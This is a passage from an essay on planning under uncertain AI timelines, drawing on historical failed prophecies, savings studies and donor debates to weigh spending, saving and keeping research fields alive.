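Stopping research training also leaves a country badly prepared if AI progress stalls. Suppose a government admits no new doctoral students from 2026, then resumes admissions in 2031. The first new students graduate in 2036. If the median forecast in 2026 is that AI will be able to do their work in ten years, there is still an even chance that it can't when they graduate.

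The best evidence on how quickly science recovers comes from Germany. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used these two shocks to compare the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the departments recovered.

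The loss of star scientists did far more damage than the loss of others because stars attract other good scientists. This suggests that losing a few people can seriously harm a field's future, even if the field keeps most of its posts.

A halt to doctoral training would be less abrupt than the dismissals, which drove out established researchers. Under a halt, established researchers would stay and their numbers would fall as they retired. But many of the dismissed scientists continued their careers abroad, so the world lost less than Germany did. If every country stopped training a kind of scientist at once, none could hire replacements from abroad. However, even AI that stalled at its 2026 level could help a new generation learn faster than German students could in 1950.

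Equipment may also matter more than it did then. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions, in which scientists who lost specialised equipment published substantially less and the effect persisted. A university that keeps its professors but sells their custom-built instruments could therefore take years to recover too.

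A funder who wants to preserve research capacity in case AI progress stalls can still cut some programmes. Given how much German departments depended on their best people, it would probably be better to keep a few strong groups, with their equipment and a handful of students each, than to spread the same cut evenly across the field.

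## When people expected the world to change soon

Closing a doctoral programme because AI may replace its graduates means giving up something of long-term value based on a forecast. People have made similar choices many times, mostly because they expected the end of the world. The most useful cases are those where someone recorded what the believers gave up and how they were worse off as a result. Measurements of what people did with their money are better evidence than stories about their devotion, which tend to be exaggerated in retelling.

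### Farmers who stopped farming

William Miller, a farmer from upstate New York, concluded from the Bible that Christ would return in 1843. When the year passed, the movement's leaders revised the date to 22 October 1844. Thousands of Americans spent that day waiting for the world to end. Many had given away or abandoned their property, and some had let their crops go to ruin, according to American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday*. Some had sold everything they owned, according to GBH's *Maybe You Noticed the World Didn't End in 1844* (2015).

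These accounts don't give numbers. A scholarly entry, *Millerites*, notes that most of the people waiting had heard the warning only recently and that their commitment varied, so a typical follower may have lost a few weeks' work rather than a farm. In a story on EGW Writings, a collection of Adventist texts, one family left twelve acres of potatoes in the ground to show their faith. The potatoes were still sound when the family finally dug them up, and they sold for $4.50 a bushel, enough to pay off the mortgage. The story comes from a religious book published in 1947, which probably would not have included families whose potatoes froze.

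The Millerites who gave up their crops lived among neighbours who had harvested theirs. The Xhosa of southern Africa had much less to fall back on when most of them stopped farming in 1856. A teenage girl named Nongqawuse said that spirits had promised to raise the dead and send healthy new cattle if the Xhosa killed all their cattle, destroyed their corn and stopped planting. Believers expected the old to become young again and nobody to lack anything. They were still planning for the future, since the spirits also told them to build houses and dig large new corn pits.

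According to *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987), the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle over thirteen months, and 40,000 people starved. At least another 40,000 left home to look for food, and the Cape government gave nearly all the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and its own African clients. Peires estimates that about 85% of men took part. That figure comes from population counts in the seven most affected chiefdoms of British-ruled Xhosaland, so the share across the whole country may have been lower.

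Part of the killing made economic sense, because a disease called lungsickness had already undercut the value of keeping cattle. It arrived by ship in 1853, and one chief lost 2,400 of his 2,500 animals. Owners couldn't eat the meat of a diseased animal or legally sell its hide, so killing an animal while it was healthy saved both. *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) shows how closely the slaughter followed the disease. Chief Anta's herds never caught it, and he refused to take part. Chief Feni opposed the movement for almost a year, then began killing in April 1857 when his own cattle fell ill, although the prophecies had plainly failed by then.

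But disease can't be the whole explanation, because the neighbouring Mfengu reportedly lost 90% or more of their cattle in places, yet nearly all refused to join in. Disease also gave no one a reason to stop planting corn. The Xhosa king, Sarhili, at first killed his cattle and kept his corn. If everyone had done the same and gone on planting, far fewer people would probably have starved.

Nongqawuse first promised the resurrection for mid-August 1856. It didn't happen, and believers were disappointed again in November, January and February. The movement ended only after another disappointment in May 1857. The new cattle weren't supposed to rise until all the old ones were dead, so believers could blame each failure on the people who had refused to kill theirs. They pressed these people harder every time, almost to the point of civil war. Peires doesn't think the believers were irrational.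 They had recently lost a war in which British troops burned their crops, and the prophecy fitted both their own religion and what missionaries had taught them about resurrection.

### Countries thought beyond saving

In 1967 the brothers William Paddock, an agronomist, and Paul Paddock, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* They expected population growth to outrun the food supply and cause mass famine in poor countries by about 1975. They thought the United States would have some grain to spare but not enough for everyone, so they recommended triage, the method army doctors use when they can't treat all the wounded. Under their plan, the United States would help the countries that food could save and send nothing to those they expected to collapse anyway, including India, Egypt and Haiti.

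This is a smaller version of the doom argument about AI, that help is wasted on people who have no future. The American government didn't follow the advice. It had sent India about a fifth of the US wheat crop in 1966, although President Johnson released the grain in small amounts to press the Indian government to invest in farming. Indian farmers then adopted high-yielding wheat descended from varieties Norman Borlaug bred in Mexico, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. India's population has almost tripled since the book appeared. Bangladesh had a terrible famine in 1974, but no famine reached the scale that the Paddocks predicted.

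If Washington had cut off food to India in 1967, people would have starved in the years when the new wheat was spreading. The Paddocks had considered new farming technology and concluded that it couldn't arrive in time. They expected too little of technology, so their mistake is a poor reason to dismiss forecasts of rapid progress in AI, but a better reason to be careful about abandoning people because of a forecast that they are doomed.

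### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, before the end of the century either human life would end, civilisation would collapse after most people had died, or a single government would rule the world and control all the major weapons. Instead, rival governments kept their nuclear weapons and didn't use them. People who expect AI either to solve every problem or to kill everyone may be leaving out a similar middle case.

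Russell was clearly overconfident, but the danger may not have been small. If the risk of nuclear war was 1% a year, the world had a 61% chance of getting from 1951 to 2000 without one. If it was 5% a year, the chance was 8%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore fairly good evidence against the higher figure but weak evidence against the lower one.

Many ordinary people shared some of Russell's fear. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) cites Gallup polls in which 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 thought there was at least a 50% chance of a world war within ten years. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%. A 50% chance within ten years means a hazard of 6.7% a year, the same as a ten-year median for transformative AI. So about half of American adults once thought a world war was at least as likely within ten years as many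 forecasters now think transformative AI is.

Expecting a catastrophe seems to have affected how much people saved. The economist Joel Slemrod reasoned that people who expect one have less reason to put off spending. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), he found that the threat had a large and statistically significant effect on private saving in the United States, but he did not consider the tests conclusive. One measure of fear in his *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) was the setting of the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moves towards midnight when its experts think the danger has grown. The clock had moved only about a dozen times by then, so there were few chances to separate the effect of fear from the effects of everything else that changed.

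Later studies used other kinds of data:

- *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), also by Slemrod, compared nineteen countries.
- Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for income, age and some psychological traits.
- Russett (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, used a long series of opinion polls and found that expecting war reduced saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

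The survey of individuals is the most convincing of these, because it compares people in the same economy. Still, people who worry about war may differ from others in ways that no questionnaire captures. American saving also fell during the 1990s, even though fear of nuclear war was much lower. Rising share prices could have hidden an increase in saving caused by greater confidence, but fear probably wasn't one of the main influences on how much Americans saved.

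People's fear of war also depended heavily on recent news. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, by the political scientist John Mueller, reports that the public worried more about a third world war after threats and troop movements than in calm periods. A household that cut its pension saving after every crisis would have ended up poorer without being any safer.

### Five dollars now or $500 later

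The cleanest measurement comes from followers of the Christian broadcaster Harold Camping, who announced that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011 and destroy the world five months later. If he was right, money would be useless to everyone after 21 May. In the two weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered 23 of his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012). They made the same offer to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgement Day but don't set a date for it.

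Participants marked every amount up to $500 that they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. The researchers flipped coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew an amount at random. A participant who had marked that amount received it four weeks later, and one who hadn't received $5 immediately. Under these rules, people do best by answering honestly.

Half of the Adventists would wait for $7 or less. All but one of Camping's followers preferred $5 now to any later amount below $500, and the exception asked for $200. The strength of their belief follows from

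5 = d × p × v

where v is the smallest later sum a person would accept, d is the ordinary discount for waiting a month and p is the chance that money will still be useful. The Adventists' median answer makes d about 0.71. If v is $500, p is 1.4%, so the typical follower was at least 98.6% sure. Raising the chance that the choice would count from 6% to 50% made no detectable difference.

The sample is small, and about half of the people who read the consent form declined. Some refused because the experiment resembled gambling or working on the Sabbath, which suggests that the strictest believers stayed out. The researchers couldn't offer more than $500, so nobody knows whether $50,000 would have changed anyone's mind.

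Members of an online forum proposed new times almost immediately after the predicted hour passed. Two hours later the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the right time was midnight in Jerusalem. When that passed too, somebody pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. The revisions continued until Camping announced on 23 May that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

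Expecting AI at some point over many years should have much less effect on a choice like this one. Someone might think AI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years and be sure that money will be worthless once it does. The chance that it arrives within four weeks is then about 1%, so this person should ask for $7.07 where an Adventist asks for $7. But over ten years, the same person should ask for four times as much as someone who ignores AI. The Adventists behaved similarly. On average they put a 40% chance on Judgement Day coming in their lifetimes, which is only about 1.3% a year over forty years, and they were willing to wait a month for a couple of dollars.

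Expecting the end may also affect how people vote. Barker and Bearce (2013) report in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance* that Americans who believe in the Christian end times are less likely to support policies against global warming. Quoted in Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, they say that believing in the Second Coming lowers by more than 12 percent the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act. According to Dolan (2013), they also expected this belief to make climate policy harder to pass, since 76% of the Republicans in their 2006 sample held it.

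Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* calls their conclusion absurd. That seems too strong, but someone can believe that Christ will return someday and still expect the world to last another thousand years. Religious belief in America is also correlated with political views that affect attitudes to climate policy anyway. A better test would compare people who expect the Second Coming within decades with people who share their religion and politics but expect it much later.

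### When the change did come

Sometimes the world did change, and people who hadn't planned for it lost money. On 4 July 1828 work began on both the Chesapeake and Ohio Canal and the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, which were competing to connect the Atlantic coast with the Ohio River. The railway reached Cumberland, Maryland, in 1842. The canal reached it in 1850, at a cost of more than $11 million, and was never extended. It carried coal until 1924 but never repaid its investors.

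The Erie Canal in New York faced the same threat from railways, but it had opened in 1825, and its tolls covered the cost of construction in about ten years, before railways could take much of its traffic. The two canals differed in the way that bednets and deworming do, because only the Erie Canal delivered most of what its backers had paid for before the new technology arrived.

Some investments remained useful after losing their original purpose. The Suez Canal opened on 17 November 1869, giving steamships a much shorter route to China. Five days later a Scottish shipyard launched the *Cutty Sark*, a sailing ship built to race home with Chinese tea. Steamers took over the tea trade within a decade. Because a ship, unlike a canal, can change its route, the *Cutty Sark* was able to switch to carrying Australian wool.

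Skills can lose their value too. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and about 40,000 by 1850, because factories with power looms could make cloth more cheaply. In Bolton, a weaver who earned more than twenty shillings a week in 1805 might have earned six in the early 1830s. For much of that time, people kept entering the trade even as wages fell, partly because it was easy to learn and other work was hard to find.

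These cases suggest that ceasing to provide for basic needs is usually the more harmful mistake. The Xhosa lost their food, which was worse than the canal investors' loss of money. But the weavers' case shows that failing to prepare for a real change can also leave families hungry.

A worker deciding whether to save for a pension can compare the loss from saving unnecessarily with the loss from failing to save. Suppose saving $5,000 a year from a $50,000 salary for ten years would raise the worker's retirement income from $20,000 to $30,000 for twenty years. At η = 1, ignoring any other discounting, saving is worthwhile unless there is more than an 87% chance that AI will make the money useless before retirement. If retirement is thirty years away, a ten-year median with a constant hazard gives an 87.5% chance that AI arrives first, which is about the threshold. The earlier example, where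 the donor was unsure how close AI was, has the same median but gives only a 63% chance, so saving is clearly better. Both comparisons assume that AI's arrival would make savings worthless, which it might not.

### Which predictions people remember

Lists of failed prophecies make any new one look foolish because people compile them by looking for failures. When a prediction of drastic change comes true, people usually remember it as foresight. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard was living in Berlin with two packed suitcases because he expected the Nazis to make it impossible to stay. He took a nearly empty train to Vienna. By his account, the same train was overcrowded the next day, and the Nazis stopped it at the border and questioned the passengers.

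Suppose people have made a hundred serious predictions of imminent transformation and ten came true. If historians put those ten under politics or the history of technology, someone who looks up "failed predictions of the end" will find only the other ninety and conclude that such predictions are always wrong. This problem can't be fixed for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The record would contain only failures whether the risk was high or low.

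Past prophecies are weak evidence about whether current AI forecasts are wrong. Camping's followers had nothing to check before 21 May, but anyone can check every few months whether AI systems are doing more of what people do, and most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Nongqawuse and Camping's followers postponed their dates only after the old ones had passed, while AI forecasters have moved theirs both earlier and later in response to evidence that came in before the predicted date.

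Good data doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The Paddocks had real figures on population and harvests and were still badly wrong about what would happen to India. Tests of AI measure what the systems can do. Predicting how those abilities will affect wages in Malawi is a further step, and it has been tested far less.

The record is more informative about behaviour. It is a reason to be suspicious of any plan that makes sense only if the change arrives on schedule, especially if the plan's supporters respond to each missed date by asking for a larger sacrifice.

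### Saving and studying in the AI boom

Some people are already changing their lives because of what they expect from AI. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, told the Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. That year Forbes reported on students who had left Harvard and MIT to work on AI safety or at AI companies. One former MIT student had worried about dying before graduation.

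These few people think about AI all day, so we can learn little from them about everyone else. In a 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association, about six in ten university computing departments reported that undergraduate enrolment had fallen. Total college enrolment in the United States rose slightly that autumn, so students seem to have been switching subjects rather than skipping college. Many were probably reacting to a poor job market for new programmers, which has several causes besides AI.

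The evidence on saving is also unclear. Long-term bond yields fell around major model releases, but we would expect them to rise if bond buyers had decided that saving was pointless. Birth rates were falling in most countries long before ChatGPT, so the trend can't show whether AI is making people reluctant to have children.

Researchers could learn more by repeating the 2011 experiment with longer delays. They could ask people when they expect transformative AI, then offer each person a choice between $500 now and a larger sum in ten years. Someone whose median estimate is ten years away, and who really believes that money will be useless once it arrives, should ask for about twice as much as a similar person who expects nothing to change.

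## Spending now, saving and hedging across arrival dates

A funder with a large budget can, and usually should, spend some of it now and save the rest, unlike a person who has to choose between $500 now and more in ten years.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend and thinks AI will arrive either in three years or in thirty. Fast programmes do all their good within three years. Slow programmes start to pay off in year ten and achieve nothing if AI arrives first, but if it comes late they do twice as much good as fast ones for the same money. Both have diminishing returns, because the best opportunities get funded first, so four times the money does only twice as much good. If F and S are the millions spent on fast and slow programmes, and q is the chance that AI comes late, then

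expected good = √F + 2q × √S

This is largest when slow programmes get a share 4q² ÷ (1 + 4q²) of the money.

| Chance AI comes late | Best share for slow programmes | Good lost by funding only fast ones | Good lost by funding only slow ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 2% | 80% |
| 25% | 20% | 11% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 29% |
| 75% | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| 90% | 76% | 51% | 13% |

A foundation that is nearly sure AI will come soon loses little by committing all its money to an early arrival date. At the intermediate probabilities in the table, committing everything to one date forfeits at least a quarter of what the money could have achieved.

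The split is more lopsided if returns diminish slowly. If doubling the money gives 87% more good instead of 41%, a 40% chance of late arrival means spending only 10% on slow programmes, and a 60% chance means spending 86%. Someone giving $1,000 gives too little to noticeably affect returns, so that donor should pick whichever kind of programme does more good with the next dollar, while the field as a whole does the hedging.

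### Which dates other funders neglect

The effect of another dollar depends on how much others are already spending. Suppose other funders spend $800 million on fast programmes and $100 million on slow ones. The foundation should put its whole $100 million into slow programmes if the chance of late arrival is at least 25%. If it were the only funder, it would give them only $20 million at a 25% chance. It should give late arrival extra weight here because other funders have left good slow projects unfunded.

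This argument has limits. Other funders may have held back because they found that the projects don't work. And if AI is thirty years away, they have decades to notice the funding gap. If they would fill it in 2032 anyway, the foundation brings the work forward by only six years, which matters a lot for training scientists but very little for a six-month study.

The arrival date that gets too little weight also varies by field. Most global health evaluators leave AI out, so a health funder who takes AI seriously may find that early arrival deserves extra weight. Toby Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk should instead give more weight to late arrival. In his essay on broad timelines for Forethought, he says that they already hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it.

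### Cook's model of fast and slow interventions

Tristan Cook built a model of this choice that runs over many years and allows saving. Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* is addressed to people who fund global health or animal welfare. A fast intervention, such as pain relief, helps only in the year the funder pays for it. A slow one, such as schooling or an animal welfare law, helps a little in the first year and goes on helping. The inputs are:

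- the interest the funder earns on unspent money
- how quickly returns diminish for each kind of intervention
- how much more good the best fast intervention does in its first year than the best slow one
- the rate at which the effects of slow interventions fade
- AI timelines
- the chance of a "heads-up", meaning that the funder learns a year ahead that AI is coming and spends everything on fast interventions
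- a discount rate for everything else that could go wrong

Slow spending adds to a stock of good works, which shrinks each year as their effects fade. In the model, the best spending schedule is the one that does the most good before AI arrives, and any good after that counts for nothing.

In Cook's main example, fast interventions do five times as much good as slow ones in the first year, but a quarter as much in the long run. Savings grow at 5%, the discount rate is 3%, and there is a 50% chance of advance warning before AI arrives. If AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, the funder spends on both kinds, and moving that date to 2030 shifts more of the money to fast interventions.

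A simplified version assumes no saving, no advance warning, a constant hazard rate for AI's arrival, and the same diminishing returns as the foundation above. Without AI, 13% of the budget should go to fast interventions. That share rises to 23% with a median arrival time of twenty years, 33% with ten years, and 49% with five years, which still leaves about half the budget for slow interventions. If slow interventions kept half their value after AI arrived, the ten-year share would be 20% instead of 33%.

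The possibility of a warning seems to be only a weak reason to save. If there is a 50% chance of a warning, a dollar saved only for that purpose has a 50% chance of being wasted. At 5% interest, the dollar would take about fourteen years to double and make up for that risk. Most fast programmes also couldn't absorb a foundation's entire endowment in one year. In a discussion of ScienceMon's *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), Cook agreed that dumping money at the last minute would be "a bit silly", but still thought it reasonable to spend faster and save less.

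Cook calls the model illustrative and sensitive to its inputs. The model also assumes that opportunities to do good stay the same over time, which is implausible for the years just before transformative AI.

### Ord on planning for a range of dates

Ord bases the case for broad timelines partly on how much experts disagree and partly on how unsure each of them is. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts, but gave only a 27% chance of its happening by then. His median was 2030, and he gave an 80% chance to dates between 2027 and some time after 2050. Kokotajlo has since shortened his timelines, but a forecaster with a spread that wide still cannot reasonably plan for a single year.

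Ord warns against two mistakes. One is to pick a convenient date because experts consider it credible, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, since it will probably last until AI is already changing the world.

If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different politicians and companies will be in charge, and unemployment may be in double digits. Ord concludes that plans for late arrival shouldn't depend on the details of today's world. Such plans can also rely on growth over many years. For example, more than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can since Ord and William MacAskill founded it in 2009.

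Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time after accounting for AI. That seems about right given his own forecasts. Even if a ten-year project became worthless once AI arrived, it would keep roughly 57% of its expected value, so it would still beat an immediate alternative if it was at least 1.75 times as good before accounting for AI.

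### Do short timelines offer more influence?

Another reason people who work on AI risk often concentrate on early dates is that they expect to have more influence if AI comes soon, because few people are working on the problem yet and the danger is greater. In January 2026 MacAskill and Mia Taylor questioned this in an essay for Forethought, comparing worlds where AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045.

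Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated how good that future would be for each arrival date. A small group is more likely to seize power if AI arrives very suddenly in 2027, and authoritarian governments are more likely to lead if it arrives in 2045. Both rated 2035 highest, 30% to 50% above 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in a 2035 world is therefore worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in a 2027 world.

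MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers who can start today may well meet that threshold and should focus on early arrival dates. They think funders probably can't meet it, because nobody knows how to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, so funders should plan for dates nearer 2035. For work that aims to make the future better rather than to prevent a takeover, they tentatively favour planning for 2045.

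The numbers are guesses, and the pair say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The likelihood of each date matters too. A funder who thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035 should plan for 2035 only if a dollar does more than three times as much good in that scenario.

### The 2026 dispute over saving

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. AI was its secondary reason for spending faster. It describes the increase as a one-off surge to fill good funding gaps now and help charities grow enough to use the larger donations it expects in future. It will now pay up to about $100 to save a year of healthy life, twice its previous limit. Two of its leaders differ on when they expect transformative AI, but the organisation generally thinks it should spend a fixed global health budget faster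 the sooner that AI will arrive.

MacAskill argues for nearly the opposite approach to most large fortunes. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson discuss keeping most of the money until the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then. AI workers would also remove the hiring problems that slow charities' expansion, and donors who adapt faster than big institutions might find extraordinary bargains.

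Whether saving beats giving now comes down to

G × c × p

where G is how many times the money grows, c is how much good a dollar does later compared with now, and p is the chance that the donor can still use the money. Saving is better if the result is above 1. If G is 10, c × p has to be only above 10%. If the money grows at 5% a year for four years, c × p has to be above 82%.

The blogger Michael Dickens assumes that savings will grow about 5% a year after inflation. In the comments on his *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), Oscar Delaney suggests 50% to 100%, based on the record of funds that bet on AI. If AI and related industries grow from 3% of the world's capital to nearly all of it, simply owning a share of them would return about thirtyfold. Dickens replies that those funds' past performance is public, so it should already be reflected in prices, and that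 shares that do very well for three to five years have tended to do worse afterwards.

**Will other donors crowd the money out?** Carol N (2026) argues that a donor who saves may end up contributing a much smaller share of total giving, in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published by Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their fortunes will grow as fast as anyone's. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* puts the value of the pledged shares at well over $100 billion once the companies go public. In Carol N's example, $1 billion could be half of all the relevant giving this year. If the donor waits for it to grow to $10 billion, it might be 1% of a $1 trillion total.

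Carol N measures impact by the donor's share of all giving, so waiting reduces the donor's impact by 98%. This measure implies that returns diminish very steeply. If four times the money does twice as much good, as in the foundation example, waiting reduces impact by about 62%, so giving now is still better, but by much less.

**Will money be any use by then?** Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *AI #181* that saved money will come too late. By then, everyone will be dead, people will have lost control, or things will be going well and money will be abundant. He calls investing in AI in order to give later "a really bad bet", partly because it speeds up AI, though he accepts some hedging. Carol N suggests that the disagreement is about more than finance. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. Someone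 who agrees can still influence a lot during the intelligence explosion, while someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction needs to act before it.

Recommendations for how much to give vary widely. According to Manifund, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5% of their money by the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%, and Mowshowitz would spend the money as quickly as possible. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* suggests giving at least 2% to 8% over the whole period before transformative AI. It suggests giving more later if transformative AI doesn't arrive, and more now if the donor is concerned about AI safety.

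Dickens, who assumes that money won't matter after AI, wants to give equal amounts each year until then. If AI is equally likely to come in five years or ten, that means giving half the money at 20% a year and the other half at 10%. Together, that is 15% of the total each year for five years, then 5% a year for the next five. The first three years add up to 45%, which is within Manifund's range. With a range of dates and a seven-year median, Dickens gives about 20% in the first year.

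Multiplying an average return by an average usefulness can badly overstate the case for saving, because the biggest returns come in the futures where money is most likely to have lost its use. Suppose there are even odds of an explosion, in which savings grow twentyfold but each dollar does only 2% as much good, and an ordinary world, in which nothing changes. The average growth is 10.5-fold and the average usefulness is 51%, and multiplying them makes saving look more than five times as good as giving now. But compared with a dollar given now, a saved dollar does 0.4 times as much good in the explosion and the same amount in the ordinary world, for an average of 0.7 times as much.

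That is a good reason to doubt the most extreme case for saving, but MacAskill thinks a dollar might do more good during the explosion, when it could hire AI researchers. His main worry is that good philanthropy may depend on learning from experience, which extra thinking can't speed up. If so, money saved for the explosion would become available before anyone knew how to spend it.

Most of this dispute is about money for reducing AI risk. ScienceMon, a biologist who gives to global health, sees less reason to delay giving, since superintelligence may have left nobody alive or nobody in need by 2040. Caleb Maresca answered that AI could instead put billions of people out of work while making capital more valuable. Savings would then grow as more people needed help. A donor who finds this plausible has a reason to save some money even for poverty relief, though governments might seize or tax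 away the gains before they can be donated.

### Leaving a field too soon or too late

If AI makes a problem cheaper to fix later, a funder can put off work on it, provided it will still be fixable. In a column, the economist Tyler Cowen (2024) argues that if $10 billion would solve a problem today and $5 billion would do it in ten years, it becomes more important to know which problems are truly irreversible. Closing a field can itself be hard to reverse, as it was in German science after 1933.

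Suppose a small research field costs $10 million a year and does $15 million worth of good a year. If it closes, rebuilding it takes eight years. If funders keep a core group going for $2 million a year, rebuilding takes two. In the three-or-thirty example, keeping the core for three years costs $6 million and, if AI arrives late, saves six years of the field's net benefit, or $30 million. Because of this option value, the core is worth its cost if the chance of late arrival is above 20%, even if it produces nothing useful in the meantime.

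The danger is greater when many funders react to the same forecast. Suppose ten funders each give a field $10 million, and a dollar there does as much good as a dollar elsewhere. Then AI reduces the value of the field's work by 20%. If the other nine stay, each funder's $10 million would now do more good elsewhere. But once four have left, the rest should stay, because the work they still fund is the field's best. If all ten decide in the same month, they all leave, and the field closes before they learn that six of them should have stayed.

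The table compares the total good done with the best possible outcome. It uses diminishing returns for the field, as before, and constant returns elsewhere.

| Value that AI removes | Best total for the field | Loss if nobody leaves | Loss if everybody leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $64 million | 2% | 39% |
| 50% | $25 million | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | $4 million | 62% | 4% |

If AI removes only a little of a field's value, ignoring AI does almost no harm, while a mass exit from the field does a great deal. Staying becomes the more harmful mistake if AI removes most of the value.

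Chris Conrad, who funds alternatives to meat, thinks funders outside AI are making the second kind of mistake. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (Conrad, 2026) compares their situation with the 2024 American election. Donald Trump had roughly an even chance of winning, but by Conrad's account most health and climate funders hadn't prepared for it, and they were caught out when Trump's administration dismantled the aid agency USAID and much of the country's main climate law. Preparing for an event can be worth the money even if the event is unlikely. One reader wondered why anyone so convinced of short timelines would stay in another field. Conrad has been asking himself the same thing, but thinks most grantmakers know their own field far better than they know AI.

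### Minimum funding, stages and review dates

Funders can protect against many of them leaving a field at once by agreeing on a minimum level of funding for each field they might leave, and on who pays for it. In the example above, ten funders could keep funding the core group for $200,000 a year each. They would also have to tell one another before they leave, which costs almost nothing.

Committing money in stages limits the loss if AI comes early. A foundation that pays $10 million up front for a ten-year institute has spent all of it no matter when AI arrives. If it instead pays $1 million at the start of each year and stops when AI makes the work pointless, it can expect to spend about $7.5 million, assuming a median arrival time of ten years. But good staff leave jobs that might end within the year. Guaranteeing salaries two years at a time gives up part of the saving but makes it easier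 to keep staff.

Funders should review each stage and decide in advance what evidence would change the plan. For deworming in Malawi, that would be local wages and prices. Dickens recalculates before every gift. Reviews should allow funders to restore spending as well as cut it, so a funder who cut slow programmes in 2026 because AI seemed five years away should set a date for restoring them.

A large organisation can also have different teams plan for different dates. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes one team working out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the organisation's other AI teams hedge across a range of dates. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. Its head of AI and biosecurity grants thinks most of this work would be worth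 doing even if transformative AI is a long way off.

The easiest grants to defend are those that do good whether AI arrives early or late. In the three-or-thirty example, a funder might have money for only one project. A fast project does 1 unit of good, and a slow one does 2, but only if AI arrives late. A project that does 1.2 units whenever AI arrives has the highest expected value of the three unless the chance of late arrival is above 60%.

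Conrad's example is cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. If AI is about to speed up the laboratory work, money is better spent on the laws that decide whether the meat can be sold, which also matter if AI progress is slow. Jackson Wagner, in the same discussion as ScienceMon, suggests reforming clinical trials and getting new medicines to poor countries quickly. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, wants to test crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and build pilot factories well before AGI, because he expects the risk of nuclear war to rise as AGI approaches. Saving money for later would not shorten the crop tests, because each takes a growing season.
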